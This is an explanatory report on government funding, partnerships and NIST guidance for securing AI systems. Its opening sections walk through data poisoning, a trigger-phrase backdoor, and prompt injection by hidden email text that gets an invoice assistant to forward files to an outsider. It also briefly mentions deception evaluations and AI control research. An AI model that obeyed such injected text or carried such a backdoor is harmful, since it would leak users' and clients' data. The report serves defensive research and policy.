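# Public research funding and public-private partnerships for securing AI systems

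## What AI security, research funding and partnerships involve

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who want to make them misbehave, copy them, or get at the information they handle. An AI system here is a trained model together with its data, software, tools and hardware, and the people who run it. Companies build most of the advanced systems. Governments fund research into how attackers break these systems and how to stop them, and their agencies work with companies and universities to turn the findings into tests, advice and standards. A public-private partnership is a standing arrangement in which public bodies and companies, often with universities, share money, staff, data or access for a common task.

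### Where attackers strike

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read their email and files. When an employee asks about last month's unpaid invoices, the assistant searches the mailbox, opens the attachments and drafts a reminder to each customer. The assistant is built around a language model, which a developer trained on an enormous body of text called the training data. Training produces billions of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Ordinary software around the model assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next step. The prompt includes standing instructions from the developer, the employee's request, and any emails or documents the assistant has just fetched. The model acts through tools, which are functions such as "search mailbox" or "send message". All of this is hosted on servers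 that usually belong to a cloud company.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts training data before the assistant exists, so that the resulting model misbehaves. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so an attacker can publish doctored pages and wait for a developer to collect them. The attacker may not need many. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in slides on attacks against chatbots that corrupting about 0.001 percent of the data can induce failures.

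A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. The invoice assistant might work normally for a year and then, on reading an email with a certain odd phrase in the subject line, send the attachments to a stranger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering a model's weights and distributing the altered copy, which is a risk for companies that download free models. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers would have to happen to use the trigger.

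Prompt injection needs no access to the model. The attacker emails the employee a message with an extra line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, ordering the assistant to forward every invoice to an outside address. When the assistant fetches the email, the line becomes part of the prompt, and the model may obey it. Researchers call it agent hijacking when injected text gets an assistant to carry out the attacker's task with its tools, in this case by sending mail. A chatbot without tools could only have given a bad answer.

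An intruder or a bribed employee can steal a model's weights by copying the file from the servers that host it. The thief can then run the model unmonitored, train away its safeguards, and practise attacks on the copy before trying them on the original. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the usual protections: strict access controls, constant monitoring, specialised hardware, and confidential computing, which shields data from the rest of the server while a chip is processing it.

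Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. The field predates chatbots, and many of its best-known cases are evasion attacks, in which small changes to an input make a trained model misread it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, cites altered images that led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. It also describes privacy attacks, in which someone extracts pieces of a model's training data by questioning it. For generative AI, which produces text or images, the catalogue lists prompt injection under four of its five headings. Prompt injection can disable a system, corrupt its output, leak private data, or turn the system to a use that its maker forbids.

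### What ordinary software security leaves open

Much of AI security is familiar to security engineers. Model weights are stored in files, and engineers have long had to protect valuable files. Mail servers, passwords and cloud accounts need the same care whether or not an organization has a model. But Vassilev and colleagues trace a further set of vulnerabilities to the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and two features of learned models explain many of them.

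A learned model has no full specification. A programmer who writes a payroll program knows, at least in principle, what it should do for every input. When it does something else, someone can find the faulty line, correct it and check that the fault is gone. The developer of a language model instead supplies examples and a training procedure. The resulting behaviour is encoded in billions of numbers that no one can simply read as rules, so if the model obeys a hostile email, there is no faulty line to correct. The developer can train it on thousands of hostile emails until it ignores them. This is good evidence that it will ignore similar emails, but weaker evidence that it will ignore a new one from an attacker who knows about the training.

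The model also reads instructions and data through the same channel. Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a command into the name field of a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers dealt with this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. An ordinary language model has no such separation, so the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email all reach it as one run of text. Developers can mark where each begins and train the model to respect the marks, but this learned behavior can fail like any other.

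A company can still limit the damage after an attacker has fooled the model. For instance, it can require a person to approve any message that the assistant sends outside the firm. Security staff call a specific safeguard like this a control. Requiring approval for every message means the assistant saves its user less time, though, and people who approve fifty messages a day stop reading them.

### The agencies, and a new official name

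Seven US federal bodies come up again and again in this work:

- NIST, part of the Commerce Department, does measurement research and writes technical guidance, most of it voluntary.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, sits inside NIST and tests advanced models with their developers.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian agency for cyber defence.
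- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, runs an Artificial Intelligence Security Center that publishes advice on deploying AI safely.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research, mostly at universities.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds ambitious, high-risk research programmes for the military.
- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies.

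In US federal documents from late 2026, "Super Intelligence", or SI, means AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs agencies to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence". The order defines SI by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so the term covers spam filters as well as the most advanced models. Engineers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. NIST retitled its long-standing AI topic page *Super intelligence* within a day of the order, but Giella found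 both terms side by side on other departments' websites.

The order has also affected CAISI, whose official name on NIST's page is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST staff still use "CAISI", the more familiar name, in headlines on the same page. The centre's work shows that a partnership need not involve payment. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, who give it access to their models. In May 2026, NIST (2026) noted that developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that government evaluators can assess the models' underlying capabilities.

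### Security by design, and four kinds of document

Much of the advice that these agencies publish rests on security by design, which means building protection into a product from the first design decisions, instead of adding it after release, and making its maker answerable for the result. The phrase comes from general software engineering. CISA took it up for its "Secure by Design" campaign, aimed at the makers of all kinds of technology, and in August 2023 two of its staff argued that AI is software and should not be exempt. Later that year, American and British agencies, with counterparts from 16 other countries, wrote the principle into joint guidelines. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, CISA likewise says that makers of AI systems must put security first throughout the life of the product.

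For the invoice assistant, this would mean that its maker, rather than the customer, decides early which training data to trust, which tools the model may use without approval and who can access the model's weights. The idea applies imperfectly to AI. A maker of ordinary software can promise to eliminate a whole class of flaw, such as one that lets attackers reach a database through a web form, because programmers know how to prevent it. An AI maker can promise the same for prompt injection only if research produces a comparable method.

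Agencies and their partners put such ideas into several kinds of document, and people often call them all "standards". The most general kind is a framework, which gives an organisation a way to arrange its work on risk. The best-known example, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, groups that work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. In December 2026 NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. A company that applied a framework to the assistant would work out what could go wrong and who is responsible, but might still not know whether outgoing mail needs approval.

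A guideline recommends particular practices. One example is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA's AI centre wrote with CISA and foreign partners for organisations that run AI systems built by others. A technical standard is more exact. A recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, sets out requirements or methods precisely enough for different organisations to apply them in the same way, and often for an outsider to check whether a product complies.

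None of these documents is binding by itself. Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote to their catalogue that NIST's guidance is for voluntary use and does not have "the force or effect of law". A binding rule is one that somebody can enforce, with a fine, a court order or the loss of a contract. A voluntary standard can easily become binding, because a law or a large customer's contract can require companies to comply with it.

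### How public money moves

The legal form of research funding affects what the government gets. Federal law sorts the ordinary funding instruments by purpose. An agency uses a procurement contract when it is mainly buying something for the government's own "direct benefit or use" (U.S. Code, *31 USC 6303*). When it mainly wants to support a public purpose, such as basic research, it uses a grant or a cooperative agreement. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a grant is for work in which the agency expects no "substantial involvement", and a cooperative agreement is for work in which it does. *Alternative Agreements for Research and Development with NASA*, a briefing paper from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, traces the distinction to a 1977 act, which Congress passed amid a belief that agencies were using grants to avoid the competition rules for contracts. Contracts come under the Federal Acquisition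 Regulations, as the University of Southern Mississippi's *Federal Funding Mechanisms* (2021) explains, while grants and cooperative agreements have a separate, shorter rulebook.

Other transaction agreements fall outside this scheme. The name comes from the 1958 law that founded NASA and let it enter into contracts, leases "or other transactions". DARPA got a similar power in 1989. Halchin (2011), in *Other Transaction (OT) Authority*, a report for Congress, noted that no statute or regulation defines the term, which covers whatever is not a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Only agencies with specific authority from Congress may use one. These agreements are appealing because the two sides can negotiate terms that a normal contract would fix, including audits, accounting methods and the ownership of inventions. In the Defense Department, a prototype agreement can lead to a production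 contract, but an agreement for research alone carries no such authority, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Research Other Transactions* page.

With a prize, the agency announces a target and pays whoever reaches it. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory and an outside partner work on a problem together. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but it may not pay the partner.

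| Instrument | Who chooses the goal | Who owns the result | How fast it can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The researcher, within a theme that the agency announces | Usually the university or company; the government gets a free licence to inventions | Months; NSF aims to decide on ordinary proposals within six |
| Cooperative agreement | The agency and the recipient together | As with a grant | Much as with a grant |
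| Contract | The agency | Usually the contractor, with a government licence and often wide rights over data and software | Slowly, often many months |
| Other transaction agreement | The agency and the partner, by negotiation | Whatever they negotiate | Often faster than a contract |
| Prize | The agency sets the target; contestants choose the method | The contestants, unless they agree otherwise | As soon as the agency publishes rules; it pays at the end |
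| Shared research agreement | The laboratory and the partner together | Usually each side owns what its own staff invent; the partner can license the laboratory's share | Once both sides sign |

Most of the friction comes from two of these columns, timing and ownership. Attackers change their methods in weeks, so a research grant that takes half a year to arrive may fund the study of an outdated attack. NSF has quicker grants for urgent work (RAPID) and exploratory work (EAGER), and the Federation of American Scientists memo recommends using them for AI security. On ownership, an article on the legal site JD Supra mentions complaints that the government overreaches when it claims rights under a typical contract. A company whose main asset is a secret model has more reason than most to stay away because of this.

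The same memo proposes a consortium under DARPA and NSF. The government would pay for staff and set the direction, AI companies would contribute access to models, computing credits and engineers, and universities would supply researchers and laboratories. An other transaction agreement would formalize the arrangement. Companies would keep full commercial rights over the results, and the government could use them for its own purposes. The consortium is one advocate's proposal and does not exist, but most real partnerships involve some mix of the same contributions.

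### Four views and the questions that divide them

People who accept all of the above still disagree about how to bring about secure AI practice. Some put public research first. They argue that companies fix the failures their customers notice but neglect work whose payoff is distant or shared with competitors, so the government has to pay for it. Others favor voluntary guidance that agencies and companies write together, because the companies know the systems, the agencies know the threats, and they can revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law. A third group would let companies lead, because they have the models, the engineers and a direct interest in protecting their own products. A fourth group wants binding security requirements, because a firm that skips precautions saves money while its customers bear much of the loss.

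A person can hold more than one of these views, and many do. Where they conflict, the disagreement comes down largely to four questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Does funded research yield defences that hold once attackers know about them and adapt? If it rarely does, the case for funding has to rest on something other than finished defences. Binding rules suffer too, because a regulator cannot usefully demand a protection that nobody knows how to build.
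2. Do the results reach guidance and products? A sound defence that stays in a research paper protects no one, and if companies solve the same problems sooner on their own, the argument for letting them lead gains ground.
3. Do organisations follow voluntary guidance, and does it make them safer? Advocates of joint guidance need a yes to both halves. Widespread neglect would favour binding rules, but only if the advice works when somebody does follow it.
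4. Can the partnerships stay funded and independent? An agency that tests models by agreement depends on Congress for its budget and on the developers for its access, and either can withdraw.

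## The case for public funding of AI security research

Advocates of public funding for AI security research usually start by arguing that companies considering only their own finances will do less of it than would be best for society. A company that pays for research gets only part of the benefit. If its staff work out how to make a model ignore hostile instructions in an email, rivals can read the paper, hire the author or copy the product. Economists call this leakage of knowledge a spillover. A company that neglects security also bears only part of the harm. When someone hijacks an AI assistant that handles invoices, the customer using it loses money and the customer's clients lose their privacy, while the developer may lose little more than a sale. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality.

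### A worked example

A worthwhile security project can go unfunded when its benefits are spread across many parties. Suppose, hypothetically, that a laboratory could spend $5 million to find a reliable way to detect backdoors in the models that companies download. Ten developers would use it, and each would save $1 million in investigations and repairs. People outside those firms, mostly customers and the customers' clients, would save another $10 million in total. The project would therefore save $20 million, but no developer would fund it alone because it would spend $5 million to save $1 million.

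The ten could split the bill, each paying $500,000 and saving $1 million. But each would save the same $1 million if it stayed out and let the other nine pay, and all ten know this. Industries sometimes overcome this problem with a joint fund, especially when they have few members and everyone can see who has paid.

If the project instead cost $12 million, it would cost more than the $10 million it would save the developers together. They would have no reason to fund it jointly, even if every developer could be relied on to pay its share, although society would still gain $8 million overall. A law that made developers liable for the outsiders' losses would raise their joint saving to $20 million and make the project worth funding, but each developer would still prefer that the others paid. A government can avoid both problems by paying for the project out of taxes.

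The government also takes on the risk that the research fails. If the $5 million project has a one-in-five chance of working, the expected gain is only $4 million, and the government should not fund it. The break-even point is a one-in-four chance. This calculation also assumes that all ten developers hear about the result and use it, which is far from guaranteed.

There is good evidence that the gap between the private and public benefits of research in general is large. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, followed American companies from 1981 to 2001. They separated what firms with similar technology learn from a company's research from the customers that firms with similar products lose because of it. The learning effect was much larger, and they estimated that society's return on company research was at least twice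 the company's own return.

Their data are old and cover research of every kind, so the factor of two is only a rough guide here. Security findings can spread fast. Researchers at the University of Texas at San Antonio studied code-writing models that recommend nonexistent software packages. An attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for a programmer to install it. According to UTSA Today (2025), the university's news service, the team reported the problem to OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI. These four competitors are based in three countries, and a fix at any of them would protect programmers who had never heard of the study.

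Attackers read the same papers as defenders and can use a published attack until developers fix the flaw. This is one reason to be careful about what public money buys. NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, the call for proposals for its main security programme, excludes projects that are mainly about offensive techniques.

### A detailed proposal

The Federation of American Scientists memo that proposed a research consortium, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), is also the most detailed application of the market argument to AI security. Kraprayoon wrote it in June 2025, while the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan. Kraprayoon concedes that companies will fix problems that drive customers away, such as a chatbot that gives bad service or a self-driving car that crashes. The memo's proposals concern three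 areas where that incentive is weak.

Developers cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, so they may not know what they have to guard against. Kraprayoon wants more research on scaling, meaning how a model's abilities change with size, and on evaluations, including tests for deception, hacking skill and help with weapons. This work is expensive and yields little that a company can sell.

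Protecting model weights and the machines that hold them is another candidate for public funding. Any company can buy access controls today, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service is much harder and would probably take several years of development. Companies may fail to coordinate on that work unless a customer makes clear that it wants this level of protection.

The remaining gap concerns AI agents, models that act on their own through tools. When many agents interact, they could coordinate without people noticing, or one agent's failure could spread until a whole system breaks down. If interactions among agents from five developers cause a loss, it is hard to say who is liable, so no developer has much reason to pay for prevention.

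The argument that the market underfunds this research is weakest for evaluations, because developers already test their models before release for their own reasons. It is strongest for interacting agents, where no company owns the whole system. IAPS, a think tank that lists the memo among its publications, asked experts to assess 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. Its recommendations to the government likewise include work on infrastructure and multi-agent systems.

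In the consortium described in the Federation of American Scientists memo, companies would get publicly paid researchers to work on their deployment problems, early access to results, and partners to share the cost and risk in return for their contributions. Better security would also help them sell to regulated industries. University researchers would get to study the internals of advanced models, which few of them could otherwise do.

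Public spending on this research is worthwhile because knowledge spreads, but giving the member companies full commercial rights over the results could slow its spread to everyone else. Kraprayoon's fallback is a patent pool, in which a company can get access to all the pooled inventions by signing a single agreement. That would help outsiders more, provided that the members let them in.

The memo also proposes an "AI Frontier Science Fellowship" at NSF, which would give doctoral students and recent graduates money, computing and time in government laboratories. A second group of fellows would spend fixed terms running small, fast grants. The fellowship would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants, and could start as a pilot of $5 million to $10 million. As evidence that fast grants work, Kraprayoon points to an earlier NSF scheme in which more than a tenth of projects had links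 to transformative results.

None of this strictly needs a new law. Agencies could begin by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds into security and assurance, the memo's word for showing that a system is reliable. Kraprayoon does not say which research would lose the money. Dedicated funding from Congress would allow a larger start and be more likely to outlast the officials who set it up.

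### What the AI Action Plan adopted

In July 2025, about six weeks after the memo, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan adopted the memo's request for clear priorities and a version of the partnership between DARPA and NSF. Its key item, quoted in DARPA (2026), directs DARPA to lead a technology programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability means working out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does. AI control means keeping a model within set limits even if it misbehaves, whereas security staff use "control" to mean a single safeguard. Adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attack.

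According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the White House justified this on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that a later national strategy for AI research was to prioritise the same subjects. The plan also asked several departments to hold what Breaking Defense described as "AI Hackathons", where outside experts would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

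The item for DARPA only partly matches the memo. It has no sum attached and does not mention stolen weights or groups of agents. It led to a programme almost a year later, in June 2026, when DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge, which is to link universities, advanced AI companies and government. Universities do the research, and participants are expected to share the results, preferably as open source, according to *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade. That fits the spillover argument better than the memo's terms do. The grant-search company Granted put the awards at $750,000 to more than $3 million each. In August the programme's forum listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.

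The closest program to the fellowship is CyberAICorps, a scholarship-for-service program meant to build a workforce in AI and cybersecurity. NSF announced its first awards in July 2026. Kraprayoon had named the program's predecessor as a model for the fellowship, but wanted the fellowship to support security researchers and the people who run their grants.

### What public money pays for now

NSF's security programme is the obvious place for a university researcher to apply. NSF expects to spend $60 million a year on it and to make about 75 awards, 60 for research and 15 for education. A research project can receive up to $1.2 million and last up to four years. Only universities and other non-profit organisations may apply. The agency prefers ideas that hold up against "strong, adaptive attackers" over fixes for one product.

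AI is one of the programme's five broad topics, and it covers attacks on AI systems, criminals' use of AI, and the use of AI to detect and respond to attacks. If NSF divided the money equally among the topics, which it does not promise to do, AI would get $12 million a year, and the protection of AI systems would get part of that.

Individual awards are small. NSF's *Securing Machine Learning from Threats Exploiting Unused Model Parameters* is a $500,000 grant to the University of California, Riverside, where researchers are studying how an attacker could exploit the many parameters that a large model barely uses after training. NSF's *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* gave the National Academy of Sciences $250,000 to set out what the field should study. NSF made this grant through EAGER, one of the quick funding mechanisms that Kraprayoon had recommended.

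NSF also funds AI institutes, which are larger and last longer. Two of those it announced in May 2023 relate to security, each with about $20 million over five years. The one led by the University of California, Santa Barbara, builds AI that helps people defend computer networks. The other, TRAILS, is led by the University of Maryland and studies trustworthy AI broadly, including law and public participation. TRAILS reported that some of its researchers have since joined a team with a $1.8 million DARPA award to develop benchmarks for the robustness of language models.

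Researchers in medicine or astronomy often download free models from public sites, adapt them with sensitive data, and have no security team to check them. NSF gave Indiana University $1.18 million to work on this problem, according to *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Sagar Samtani's team will first identify the open models scientists use most and map their weaknesses. It will then build tools that help scientists judge the risk, choose a safer model or generate a patch. Finally, it will test the tools with Jetstream2, a national cloud service that serves hundreds of federally funded research projects.

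VERITAS, a three-year project at Illinois, is meant for the same users (University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, *NSF backs new effort to secure scientific AI*, 2026). Anita Nikolich's team wants to make checking models, datasets and automated systems a routine part of scientific computing, because ordinary security tools can miss the ways attackers compromise them.

Electric grid operators use AI to detect faults and classify disturbances, and an attacker who manipulates its inputs could make it misread an ordinary event and trigger the wrong response. The Energy Department has selected a project in which Qinghua Li of the University of Arkansas plans to build an automated toolkit that looks for such weaknesses in chains of connected models. Most earlier research examined one model at a time. Brookhaven National Laboratory and Southern Methodist University are partners. The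 University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026) put the award at $750,000, but as of August the department had not yet made it official.

*New funding supports AI safety research and training at UT San Antonio* (Clayton, 2026) describes a newly funded project that will teach students to find and fix security flaws in AI-written code, with the aim of making autonomous agents safer. This is on the edge of AI security, since the flaws are in the model's output and the model itself may be working normally.

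### Securing AI, or using AI for security

The best-known recent partnership is mostly about using AI to defend other things, though its plan includes some AI security. On 22 December 2025, NIST announced $20 million for two centres run by MITRE, a non-profit corporation that operates research centres for the government. One is for manufacturing, and the other is the AI Economic Security Center to Secure U.S. Critical Infrastructure from Cyberthreats. NIST's stated aims included reducing "risks from reliance on insecure AI", and MITRE (2025) said the centres would draw on ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

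The projects that followed have less of it. In August 2026 NIST said the cyber centre would build AI agents that very quickly detect attacks on power grids, water plants, banks and hospitals and repair the damage. The manufacturing centre's first project aims to increase drone production capacity tenfold within two years. Both are two-year sprints. CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* reports a different worry from Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, that technologists build such centres for one another and leave out the people who run the infrastructure. He said water and power operators needed a real say.

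Both centres now contribute to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 research challenges, from childhood cancer to fusion of data on biological threats. None is about securing AI systems, but some of the money can still fund such work, as the Arkansas project shows. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), that project was one of 278 selected from a call worth about $294 million, in which first-phase awards last nine months and are capped at $750,000. Selected projects may still go unfunded, because the department reserves the right to cancel during negotiations, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

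The British government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference in November 2024 with £8.2 million, about $10 million at the time. LASR (2024) lists its partners as the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs innovation programmes. According to the University of Oxford, the money supports a first group of ten doctoral students there, and a separate centre studies AI supply chains. Even this laboratory has a mixed remit, since the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes a mission to reduce risks both "to and from AI".

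| Programme | Public money | Share that concerns securing AI |
|---|---|---|
| NSF security programme | $60 million a year | Part of one topic in five |
| Indiana, open models in science | $1.18 million | All |
| Arkansas, AI in the power grid | $750,000, if the department confirms it | All |
| British laboratory | £8.2 million at launch | Most |
| NIST-MITRE centres | $20 million | Some; mainly AI for manufacturing and cyber defence |
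| Energy Department's Genesis call | About $294 million | A few projects at most |
| Genesis Mission as a whole | More than $5 billion | None of the listed challenges |

These rows overlap and cover different periods, so they can't be meaningfully added up, but the differences in scale are still clear. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) put investment in AI by American firms at $109.1 billion in 2024. That is about $1,800 for every dollar in NSF's annual security programme, most of which goes to subjects other than AI. Applying Kraprayoon's 5 to 10 percent to the Genesis commitments alone would yield $250 million to $500 million. Much of what agencies contribute to Genesis is data and facilities, which can't be redirected this way, but even a small part of that sum would change the field.

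The market argument does not determine how to divide money between securing AI and using it for defence. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a similar public-goods argument for using AI to harden critical software before attackers have superhuman tools. That may well be a good use of money, but it does little to protect a company whose AI invoice assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email.

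### Would companies pay for it anyway?

One objection to public funding is that AI companies can pay for security research themselves. A firm that spends billions on computing can easily afford a $5 million security project, and a serious breach could cost it far more. If companies would fund this work anyway, a federal grant mostly frees their money for other uses.

The objectors have a stronger argument in market share than in wealth. Even a rich developer would lose money by spending $5 million to save $1 million. But the worked example assumed ten equal developers, whereas a handful of companies build the most advanced models. A developer large enough to save $6 million from the project would pay for it alone and let the others benefit.

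Companies do pool money for security, too. In late 2024 Alpha-Omega, an open-source security fund supported by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, helped organise an audit of 25 widely used open-source AI projects. Korczynski and Korczynski, whose firm took part, say the auditors looked for both ordinary software flaws and AI-specific ones. Many of the projects are shared infrastructure for training and running models, the kind of software that free riding should leave unexamined.

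The Indiana project has a similar history. In 2023 the security company Robust Intelligence made a gift to Samtani's laboratory, which students used to collect open models and check their source code for vulnerabilities. The results went into a database of AI risks, according to the Kelley School of Business, which houses the laboratory. Critics can fairly ask why NSF is now paying for the next stage. It is probably because the new tools are for scientists who use free models and buy nothing from a security company, although nobody can know whether another gift would have come.

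Kraprayoon answers the objection by choosing subjects that companies neglect. AI Forge has the same rationale. Its launch announcement, which Granted quotes, describes national security problems that "lack immediate commercial applications". This argument is less convincing for interpretability, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have staff who work on it, so a grant there needs a different justification. Defending a model in a military setting, where the enemy can tamper with its sensors, is more clearly neglected.

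Grant rules can also limit the displacement of private spending. NSF's security programme excludes companies. The Department of Energy lets them join Genesis projects, but a for-profit participant must cover at least 20 percent of its own research costs, and half the cost of demonstration and commercial work. In Britain, the University of Oxford describes the laboratory's funding as "catalytic", meaning that the first public money should attract substantial sums from industry. A matching rule limits how much of its own spending a company can replace with public money, though it does not prove that the company would otherwise have spent nothing.

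Evidence from other fields suggests that public research money tends to attract private money. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) compared industries across rich countries, using changes in defence budgets to isolate the effect of government funding. A 10 percent rise in publicly funded research raised companies' own research spending by roughly 5 percent. This is an average over many industries, few of which had as much private capital as AI has now.

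A subtler kind of displacement, through higher salaries, may matter more. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending is salaries and that the supply of scientists grows slowly, so some of the extra money raises the pay of people who would have done research anyway. He calculated that estimates which ignore this may overstate the benefit of research policy by 30 to 50 percent. AI security has few experienced researchers, and AI companies can outbid any university for them. This is a good reason to put the fellowship ahead of larger grants, because training adds researchers, while a grant may only move existing ones around. But a doctoral student who starts now will finish around 2030, so the fellowship will do little for the systems that companies are deploying today.

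## The case for voluntary guidance written jointly

A company that installs an AI assistant today has to secure it using what is already known. Advocates of voluntary guidance argue that much of the necessary knowledge exists but that no single group has all of it. They want companies, researchers and public agencies to write the guidance together, and each organisation to decide how much of it to follow.

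### What each party knows

The developer of the invoice assistant knows how it trained the model and which tools the model can call. University researchers know which attacks have worked on similar models, often because they invented them. The customer's security staff know who can reach the mailbox and which safeguards employees will quickly bypass. Intelligence agencies know something about what foreign attackers are attempting. Any of these groups would leave gaps if it wrote the guidance alone. Researchers might demand a protection that triples the cost of running the model, and a developer has little reason to publicise a weakness it cannot fix.

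A public body adds neutrality to jointly written guidance. Companies are reluctant to adopt a rulebook that a competitor wrote, and their lawyers worry when rivals meet in private to agree on how to build products. NIST sells no AI, so competitors can send engineers to the same NIST workshop. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) counted more than 290 private AI organisations with research agreements under the consortium that CAISI runs. NIST also cannot fine anyone, which probably makes engineers more willing to describe their products' weaknesses to NIST than to a regulator.

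Advocates also argue that guidance can be updated faster than law. Congress rarely revisits a technical law within a year or two of passing it, while NIST can revise its guidance whenever its staff finish the work. In August 2025, for example, NIST issued a minor release of its main catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), that added three entries and revised several others without waiting for a new edition.

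There is an audience for voluntary guidance. Cisco quotes a World Economic Forum survey in which 66 percent of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity more than anything else in the coming year, but only 37 percent had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them. Some organisations without such a process may lack time or interest more than advice, so the survey doesn't prove that guidance would help them.

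### A shared catalogue of attacks

People who write guidance together need to agree on what its terms mean. "Poisoning", for instance, can mean corrupting the training data or tampering with the finished model, and the two call for different protections. NIST's catalogue of attacks, AI 100-2, exists largely to settle such definitions. It is also a small example of the partnership that advocates have in mind. Vassilev and five colleagues wrote it, and they came from NIST, the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), Britain's AI Security Institute, Northeastern University and Cisco.

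They first separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI. Within each, they sort attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The hostile email to the invoice assistant, for example, is an attack on a generative system after deployment. The attacker can control something the model reads and doesn't need to know anything about its weights. Someone who plants doctored web pages attacks during training and needs influence over the training data. Sorting attacks this way helps a defender rule some out. A company that buys a finished model and never retrains it has no training data of its own for an attacker to poison, though it still has to worry about what its supplier did.

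Each kind of attack also has an identifier, so other guidance can cite it exactly. The catalogue describes mitigations alongside the attacks, but it is mainly a reference work and sets no requirements to comply with.

The catalogue needed an update for agents. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor on 9 November 2026 and invited comments until 18 December. The author list now includes someone from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and no longer has a Cisco affiliation. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems and has a separate index for them, according to NIST (2026). The previous edition appeared in March 2025, so the revision took 20 months to reach a public draft. That is quick for a reference work that reviews a large literature, but slow compared with the development of AI agents.

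### From concept paper to outline

NIST has started a series of control overlays to help security managers decide which settings to change, which they can't learn from a list of attacks. NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, contains hundreds of controls for every kind of computer system. Federal agencies must use it for their own systems, and many companies use it by choice. Few systems need every control, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. A control overlay adapts this material to one kind of system by selecting controls, adding to them and explaining how they apply.

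NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* traces the idea to a workshop on another document, the Cyber AI Profile, where participants' feedback led NIST to plan "implementation-focused guidelines". In their slides, Pillitteri and Vassilev also complain that existing guidelines are often very high-level, and say that organisations need ones that assessors can apply consistently.

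In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper and opened a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service. Anyone interested could join, discuss the overlays with the NIST staff in charge and comment as the work went on, according to NIST (2025). Normally an agency publishes a finished draft and collects letters about it, by which time its authors have settled the structure. The concept paper proposed five use cases:

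- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

The next public step was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST issued for a workshop on 14 January 2026. NIST (2026) explains that its method is to match each attack in AI 100-2 with controls from the general catalogue that could counter it. It notes which of these an organisation should already have, because they belong to the moderate baseline, and then adapts the controls to the use case.

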